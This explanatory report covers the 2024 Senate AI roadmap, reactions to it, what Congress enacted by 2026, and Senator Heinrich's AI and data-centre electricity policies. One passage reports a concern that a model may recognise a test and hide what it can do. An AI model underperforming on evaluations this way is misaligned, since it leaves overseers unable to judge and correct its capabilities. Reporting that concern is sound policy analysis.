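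They also believe that existing consumer protection and civil rights laws must apply to AI. They write that an opaque system "may be unacceptable" where a law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works. For example, lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, so a bank could not just say that the decision came from an AI model nobody can explain.

The senators are less definite about new rules. They say committees should look for gaps in existing law and, "if necessary", place requirements on high-risk uses case by case. They also ask committees to consider "whether there is a need" for further standards to hold developers, businesses or users liable for harm. On discrimination, they only acknowledge that "some have concerns" about AI's unequal effects on different groups.

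The roadmap's passage on jobs begins with the widespread fear among workers, from manual staff to executives, that AI will affect their employment. The senators encourage legislation on retraining and favour a bill that would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure the effects of automation. They say committees should explore solutions and develop a policy if general-purpose AI displaces workers on a large scale, but they do not suggest one. They also leave immigration policy unsettled, asking committees to consider improving the system for highly skilled scientists and engineers.

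For elections, the group recommends watermarking digital content and recording where it came from. It encourages companies to protect voters from "objectively false" AI content while respecting free speech, but it does not endorse a ban on deceptive deepfakes of candidates.

The group's recommendations on other deepfakes vary in strength with the harm. It says committees should "develop legislation" on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and it "supports consideration" of legislation on intimate images shared without consent. For the unauthorized use of a person's voice or likeness, it says committees should consider whether any law is needed.

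### Long-term risk and national security

The senators urge, but do not require, companies to test AI systems in detail and not to release any that fail to meet standards the industry itself would set.

The working group asks committees to consider regulating AI systems based on what they can do. Experts at its forums had also proposed rules based on the computing power used to train a model or on the model's intended use. Under the capability approach, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might face stricter rules even if its developer sold it as an office assistant. The group also says committees should develop a framework for deciding when the government ought to require tests before release. If tests cannot measure a capability well enough, committees could use a substitute measure in the meantime.

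Mowshowitz thought the focus on capabilities was right but worried about relying on tests. Testers can miss an ability because they prompt the model badly, or because the model recognises the test and hides what it can do. He also noted that the group had treated release as the dangerous moment, although a sufficiently capable system might cause harm while still inside a company.

The national security section covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The senators note that experts disagree about its definition. They encourage committees to define it better, assess how likely it is and how dangerous it would be, and then develop "an appropriate policy framework".

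The same part of the roadmap includes two of its most far-reaching ideas. One is a framework for deciding "when, or if" to put export controls on powerful AI systems. The other is a process for determining when a system is so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, much as the Energy Department does with nuclear weapons information. Either could greatly restrict what a company may publish or sell, but the senators do not propose a threshold for either.

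The working group is similarly cautious about autonomous weapons, asking committees to assess whether to write parts of the Pentagon's policy into law or require notifications about the weapons' development and deployment.

### How people responded

Civil rights groups were mostly disappointed. In The Leadership Conference's *AI Roadmap Reflects a Step Toward Bipartisanship, Congress Must Do More* (2024), the group's president, Maya Wiley, who had attended the first forum, called the roadmap "a first small step". Within a week she was harsher, telling Roll Call that the framework was almost entirely about investments that would "bolster Big Tech". The roadmap also has passages on privacy and existing law, but she was right that its new protections are vaguer than its spending plans.

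Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected many of the other reactions in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union wanted audits to be mandatory, people to be told when AI is used in decisions about them, and discriminatory systems to be withdrawn if developers cannot fix them. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the forums "a stalling tactic". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had taken part in one forum, said that many guests had stressed research on AI's social effects but that the senators favoured narrow technical work.

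On 20 May 2024, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and 52 other organizations and advocates published a "shadow report" titled *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (EPIC, 2024). Contributors included AI Now, Color Of Change and the Open Markets Institute (Friends of the Earth, 2024). They argued that lawmakers who begin with "industry in the driver's seat" will fail the public and worsen AI's existing harms (Axios, 2024). They wanted Congress to start from a decade of research on those harms.

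The guest lists only partly support this complaint, since unions and civil rights groups took part throughout. The critics have a stronger case about the result, because industry got specific funding priorities while the critics mostly got suggestions for further study.

Technology companies were pleased with the roadmap. TechNet, a network of technology executives, applauded its funding plans and said they would spread opportunity "beyond Silicon Valley". Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, another industry group, liked that it did not put AI regulation under a single new agency. Outside industry, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2024) welcomed the acknowledgement that AI bias is real, and Gastfriend (2024), in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Applauds Release of Senate AI Roadmap*, called the roadmap an important step towards responsible AI.

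People concerned about catastrophic risk disagreed about how much they had gained. The roadmap does not mention extinction, and refers to "existential" risk only in its summary of the eighth forum. The economist Tyler Cowen, a guest at the innovation forum, cited the roadmap as evidence that the AI safety movement was fading. Mowshowitz wished the senators had written more plainly and boldly, but found it "hard not to consider this a win" because the roadmap included the most important safety proposals. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, also welcomed the passage on AGI. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), he nevertheless called for binding regulation and faster action.

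Schumer replied to the critics that writing bills was the committees' job. "We're not kicking the ball down the road," he told reporters, according to The Hill. He predicted that Congress could pass several bipartisan bills by the end of 2024. He was right about procedure, because the working group had no power to approve legislation. But he had promised legislation a year earlier, and as majority leader he largely decided which bills reached the Senate floor. Young was more cautious. When asked a week before the release whether Congress would pass a big AI regulation bill, he answered, "Not in the really near term."

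### What Congress did next

The Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI and elections the day the roadmap came out. None became law before that Congress ended. Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, and Schumer lost his power over its schedule.

| Recommendation | Wording in the roadmap | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $32 billion a year for non-defence AI | A goal to reach "as soon as possible" | Not met; about $3 billion in fiscal 2024 |
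| National AI Research Resource | Authorize it "by passing the CREATE AI Act" | Not enacted at the last recorded step, a House committee vote in June 2026 |
| Comprehensive privacy law | "Supports" | Not enacted as of August 2026 |
| Intimate deepfakes | "Supports consideration of legislation" | Enacted in the Take It Down Act, May 2025 |
| Notifications about autonomous weapons | "Assess" whether they are necessary | Yearly reports required by the fiscal 2025 defence law |
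| Testing before release | "Develop an analytical framework" | No general federal requirement as of June 2026 |

Congress acted on two subjects where the senators had been tentative in their roadmap, but did not pass the research and privacy bills they had clearly endorsed. Cost and scope probably explain this better than the roadmap's wording does. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. That is a much smaller task than regulating personal data across the economy.

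The weapons reports are the most likely example of the group's direct influence, since Heinrich's office says he proposed a similar amendment in 2024. They also had the advantage of being in the yearly defence bill.

Congress has moved slowly on broader rules. In June 2026, TechNet responded to a House discussion draft for a national AI framework, which had not yet been formally introduced. Two months later, The Leadership Conference was still calling for enforceable federal legislation on AI and privacy in *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026).

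The spending gap is the easiest result to measure. NITRD puts non-defence AI research and development at $3.12 billion in fiscal 2023 and $2.98 billion in 2024, about 9 per cent of the roadmap's $32 billion target. Congress had settled the 2024 budget before the roadmap came out, so the 2024 figure is a baseline, not evidence that the senators failed to persuade anyone.

Later figures are less certain. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* reports that the government invested roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, which would be about a fifth of the $16 billion the NSCAI recommended for that year. But the $3.3 billion matches what NITRD's table lists as the agencies' request, and actual spending may have been lower because Congress held the National Science Foundation at its 2024 level that year. For fiscal 2026, the target year, the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information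 Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) gives a request of $2.8 billion for AI research, including military agencies.

These totals cover only research and development, whereas the roadmap would also fund items such as election grants and new government computer systems. A broader count would narrow the gap, but hardly by $29 billion. One new civilian programme, an "American science cloud" at the Energy Department, received $150 million in July 2025, according to *$150M DOE Science Cloud Anchors New Federal AI Push* (Almeida, 2026). The money came from a budget law that passed without any Democratic votes, so the working group's bipartisan approach had little to do with it.

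Military AI, for which the senators had set no target, has grown much faster. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* counted 1,319 Defense Department AI contracts in 2026, twice as many as in 2024. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* put their potential value at $90.7 billion, or 98.9 per cent of the federal total. Potential value is the most the government could pay over the life of a contract, so it is not comparable with a yearly research budget.

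## What does he say about AI's risks, and which rules does he support?

Heinrich has spoken in most detail about harm that people do to one another with AI, such as faking a musician's voice or misusing children's data. He wants Congress to act early against the clearest abuses and leave ordinary uses alone. Most of the rules he has backed fit that approach. They cover deepfakes, content labels and experiments at banks, and would do little to control how companies build their most powerful models. His biggest legislative result of 2026 was an energy law he helped negotiate, which President Trump signed on 3 December. Heinrich's office had promised that it would make data centres pay for the power lines they need.

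### Misuse

When ChatGPT and image generators became popular, other legislators began asking Heinrich for meetings about the caucus and "this stuff", according to *Heinrich named leader in TIME AI 100*, from his office. In July 2024, he told small-business owners in Albuquerque that AI would provide very good tools but that people with bad intentions would use some of them, the Rio Rancho Observer reported in *Heinrich hosts AI 'fireside' chat with small business owners*. He said "the biggest risk" was that Congress would not adequately regulate uses that were obviously harmful or even criminal.

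Heinrich argued for setting limits on AI early because he thought they were very hard to add once an industry had become huge. Colleagues who had been in Congress in the internet's early years told him they had chosen not to set limits then. He said the country had made the same mistake with social media and young people, so protecting children and their data from AI was urgent.

He did not want to discourage most uses. He guessed that 99 per cent of the public would use AI for something completely legitimate, and was hopeful about cheap chatbot tutors for students who get little time with a teacher.

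Heinrich's approach starts with abuses that people already recognise. This partly avoids the usual objection to early regulation, that legislators may write the wrong rules because they cannot predict how a new technology will develop. The approach helps less with dangers nobody has seen yet, because by the time a use is obviously harmful, the industry may be as large as the one he was warning about.

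### Civil liberties and creative work

*Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Senator Martin Heinrich's office, lists "real risks" to civil liberties, data privacy, intellectual property and the right "to be treated as individual Americans". The page does not explain the last phrase, which probably refers to automated systems that judge a person by the behaviour of similar people.

Heinrich told the working group's forum on transparency in November 2023 that people deserve to know when AI has produced what they see or made a decision about them, according to *Heinrich Convenes AI Insight Forums On Transparency And Intellectual Property*, published by his office. He said that for high-risk uses, people also need to understand in detail how a system works and how to correct its errors. This standard is stricter than the roadmap's, which applied only where existing law already requires an explanation.

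Heinrich predicted at the copyright forum that creative industries would be among those most affected by generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. He called for "clear guardrails" to protect intellectual property and pay creators fairly, and said AI should be a tool for creators rather than replace them. A month earlier he had discussed the subject with the novelist George R.R. Martin and Melanie Moses, a professor at the University of New Mexico.

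In the 2024 talk he applied this to a musician's voice. He said the musician should own it and unauthorised deepfakes should be illegal, so that anyone who wants to use the voice has to negotiate and pay. He again went further than the roadmap, which left open whether such a law was needed. His example does not settle the larger copyright dispute over whether a company must pay for the songs it uses to train a model that imitates nobody in particular.

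### Jobs and human control

On jobs, Heinrich has mainly backed efforts to help people adapt to AI. He said in April 2026 that wider access to AI could "prepare American workers for the future". His office says he also helped secure $762,000 in August 2025 for New Mexico State University to develop AI lessons and train schoolteachers. These measures may help students find work, but they would not slow automation or support people who lose their jobs to it.

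His most relevant remarks on human control also come from the transparency forum, where he said that many of the most successful AI designs of recent years were too complicated for people to understand. He wanted progress on tools for interpreting the decisions of existing systems and on research into designs that are "more interpretable or controllable" from the beginning.

The second idea is more ambitious because a company would have to replace a design that works well with one that people can follow or steer. Heinrich presented both ideas as research problems. He did not propose a rule based on the same concern in these remarks, such as one forbidding companies to use a system in high-risk settings until people could explain its decisions.

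Heinrich joined the roadmap's request for further study of artificial general intelligence, but that request does not reveal how dangerous he thinks the technology is. His emphasis on misuse does not mean that he dismisses superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or the possibility of human extinction.

When he reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in April 2026, Heinrich said in a statement that Congress must "rein in" AI's potential harms and put "the right safeguards" in place. The bill would pay for testing AI systems but would not require a company to fix or withdraw a system that fails.

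### Deepfakes, labels and bank experiments

Heinrich's proposals on synthetic media come closest to the early rules he called for. He co-sponsored the DEFIANCE Act, which his office says would hold people accountable for spreading sexually explicit deepfakes without the subject's consent. The bill is separate from the Take It Down Act of 2025.

He also introduced the COPIED Act, which would set federal guidelines for marking, authenticating and detecting AI-generated content. The bill is meant to protect journalists, actors and artists from theft of their work and would penalize violators. A well-known weakness of marking is that it depends on cooperation. A company can build labels into its image generator, but a fraudster can use software that doesn't add them, so a picture without a label may still be fake.

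His office lists both bills as "successful policy initiatives", but it says only that he "advanced" one and "introduced" the other, not that either became law.

The Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act would help banks and other regulated firms try out AI under supervision. Heinrich reintroduced it in July 2025 with Rounds, the Republican Thom Tillis and the Democrat Andy Kim. The bill would create "innovation labs" at seven federal regulators, including the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, according to *Heinrich, Rounds, Tillis, Kim Reintroduce Legislation Supporting AI Innovation in Financial Services*, from Heinrich's office.

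A firm would apply to its main regulator. A bank, for example, might ask to test an AI model that assesses loan applications. The firm would have to show that its project would serve the public interest, including consumer protection, and would improve efficiency or competition without endangering the financial system as a whole.

Heinrich argues that good rules should draw on real uses, and a regulator could learn things from a supervised trial that it would not learn from a company's sales material. The bill would reach only firms that applied for a trial, and its effect on consumers would depend on how strictly each regulator judged applications. Another Heinrich bill that favours adoption, the Health Tech Investment Act of April 2025, would encourage the use of AI-enabled medical devices for patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people.

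### Who should pay for data centres' electricity?

In 2026 Heinrich pressed hardest for binding rules on the cost of powering AI. *GRID Savings Act*, a summary from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, cites an estimate that data centres could use up to 15.3 per cent of American electricity by 2030, compared with 4.5 per cent now. Utilities expect demand to rise by 166 gigawatts by the same year, whereas a few years ago they were forecasting a rise of 24 gigawatts.

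A data centre pays for the electricity it uses, but not always for the new lines and equipment needed to serve it. A utility can spread those costs across all its customers' bills. The owner of a new power plant, by contrast, has to pay for the upgrades needed to connect it and put up money to show that the project is serious.

In March 2026 the White House persuaded seven large technology companies to sign a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to cover such costs themselves. About 200 companies have now signed, but the pledge has no means of enforcement, as Latitude Media noted in *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge*. Heinrich said on a podcast, "Pledges are great, but show me the reality," according to Siegel (2026) in *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*.

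His answer was the GRID Savings Act, which he introduced on 3 August. It would give the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate grid, authority over how very large electricity users connect to it. *GRID Savings Act Section-by-Section*, from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, sets out what FERC's rule would have to contain:

- Large users would pay directly for certain connection costs, and up front for upgrades to the wider network.
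- They would provide financial security, so that other customers would not have to pay if a project failed.
- The estimated and final costs would be public, along with the alternatives considered.
- They could choose to fund additional long-distance lines in return for a right to use the transmission system.

The House preferred to work through the states. Its Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, would require each state's utility regulator to consider a federal standard under which large data centres pay the full cost of the upgrades they need. The bill's Republican sponsor, Gabe Evans, said in Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands* (2026) that it "does not impose a federal mandate." A House committee approved the bill 52 to 0.

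| | Ratepayer Protection Act | GRID Savings Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who would pay | Data centres using 100 megawatts or more | Any customer using 150 megawatts or more |
| Costs covered | Power generation, transmission and local distribution | Transmission |
| Who would decide | Each state | FERC |
| Binding on data centres | Only where a state adopts the standard | Yes |

The House standard is therefore broader, but states could reject it after considering it. Heinrich's rule would be mandatory but would not cover new power plants or local lines. It would also have little effect in most of Texas, which has its own grid and, according to Latitude Media, more large users waiting to connect than anywhere else in the country.

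### The block of 17 September

The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3. On 17 September its supporters asked the Senate to approve it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Heinrich objected. KFYI's *Democrat Blocks Bill On Data Center Electricity Costs* (2026) reported that he called for "real legislation with real teeth" in place of voluntary pledges and suggestions to states. He then sought unanimous consent for his own bill, and Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, objected.

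Jon Husted, the Ohio Republican who sponsored the Senate version of the House bill, noted its bipartisan support and said the Senate had missed a chance to act before the midterm elections. He had argued for it more fully in July. States could enforce the proposed standards once they adopted them, according to *Husted leads bill to protect Americans from footing the bill* (2026), from his office. A data centre would then remain responsible for the cost of its upgrades even if it later cut back operations or left the grid.

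Evans's own description of the bill confirms that Heinrich was right about its legal force. But Latitude Media counted 18 states that already had special electricity rates for data centres in effect or approved, and half of those states had Republican governors. These rates typically apply to sites of 50 megawatts or more, so they cover smaller sites than either bill in Congress. A duty to hold hearings might have prompted other states to adopt similar rates.

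His plan also raised a question about federal power over how large customers connect to the grid, which states have traditionally controlled. Energy Secretary Chris Wright agreed with Heinrich on this point, having argued in October 2025 that FERC already had authority over large customers joining the interstate system. In June 2026, FERC's commissioners unanimously declined to take control of these connections. They ordered regional grid operators to justify or rewrite their own rules, which Latitude Media expected to be much faster than writing a national rule.

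The argument for blocking the bill was that a weak law can reduce the pressure on Congress to pass a stronger one. That made sense only if Congress was likely to pass something stronger soon. Heinrich had reason to think it might, because he was one of four senators negotiating a much larger energy bill, which they made public later that month.

### The American Affordability and Jobs Act

Heinrich negotiated the bill with Mike Lee, the Republican chairman of the energy committee, and Shelley Moore Capito and Sheldon Whitehouse, the senior Republican and Democrat on the environment committee. It mainly speeds up federal approval of power lines, pipelines, mines, and wind and solar farms. It also requires data centres to pay for "all of their associated transmission costs", according to *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver*, from the Senate Energy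 and Natural Resources Committee.

The four senators released a revised text of the bill on 7 November. In *Heinrich, Whitehouse, Capito, Lee Release Substitute Amendment*, from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, they called the changes clarifying and technical, and Heinrich said the bill still made data centres pay for the grid upgrades they cause. Two days later the Senate voted 73 to 25 to move ahead with the bill, as Duyshart and Nober reported in *U.S. Senate Energy and Natural Resources Ranking Member introduces legislation*.

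The Senate passed the bill on 19 November by 62 votes to 33. Most of Heinrich's own party opposed it, with 14 Democrats in favour and 31 against (Henderson, 2026, *Senate Passes Permitting Bill 62 to 33, Heads to the House*). Mike Rounds, who runs the AI caucus with Heinrich, was one of only two Republicans to vote no, because the bill expanded federal power over transmission lines.

Democratic opponents said the bill weakened environmental rules too much and lacked the support of most tribal groups, although Heinrich said he had worked to include tribes' suggestions in the revised text. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wanted to ban data centres from federal public lands. Jeff Merkley, also an Oregon Democrat, wanted to exclude them from the bill's protection against future presidents cancelling permits. Neither senator got a vote on his proposal.

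Congress finished work on the bill on 1 December, and the White House celebrated its completion in *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026). Trump signed it two days later, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). Heinrich got a stronger measure eleven weeks after he blocked the earlier one.

How much it will save households is less certain. His office's September summary mentions only transmission, but new power plants can also raise bills. The savings will depend largely on how regulators decide which costs to assign to each data centre, since a new line often serves several customers.

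### Frontier AI and the Senate of 2027

In the autumn of 2026, other senators were working on more extreme dangers. A researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic had warned that people building the technology believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was drafting a safety bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Gold's sources thought it was the only such bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

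Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, wanted much stricter rules. On 23 September, he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, called for considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Ben Ray Luján, the other senator from New Mexico, proposed a select committee.

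In the 2024 roadmap, Heinrich and three other senators asked committees to consider rules for models with dangerous capabilities, so his record is closest to the Klobuchar draft. A ban on superintelligence would go far beyond the roadmap and the bills he has sponsored. This isn't enough to predict his vote on either proposal, because the roadmap is more than two years old and he did not write it alone.

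His influence should grow in January 2027, when Democrats are due to control the Senate. As ranking member, he is in line to chair the Energy and Natural Resources Committee. He said in August that making data centres pay for their grid connections would be a top priority if he got the post. The December law may already require part of this. If so, he would monitor how regulators apply it and perhaps seek rules on the costs it does not cover.

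As chairman, he could decide which bills the committee considers and call hearings on the Energy Department's laboratories, including their tests of what information AI models can provide about nuclear weapons. He would have less control over a general law on AI safety. The Senate sent both his 2019 research bill and the CREATE AI Act to the Commerce Committee, and could well send rules for AI developers there too.
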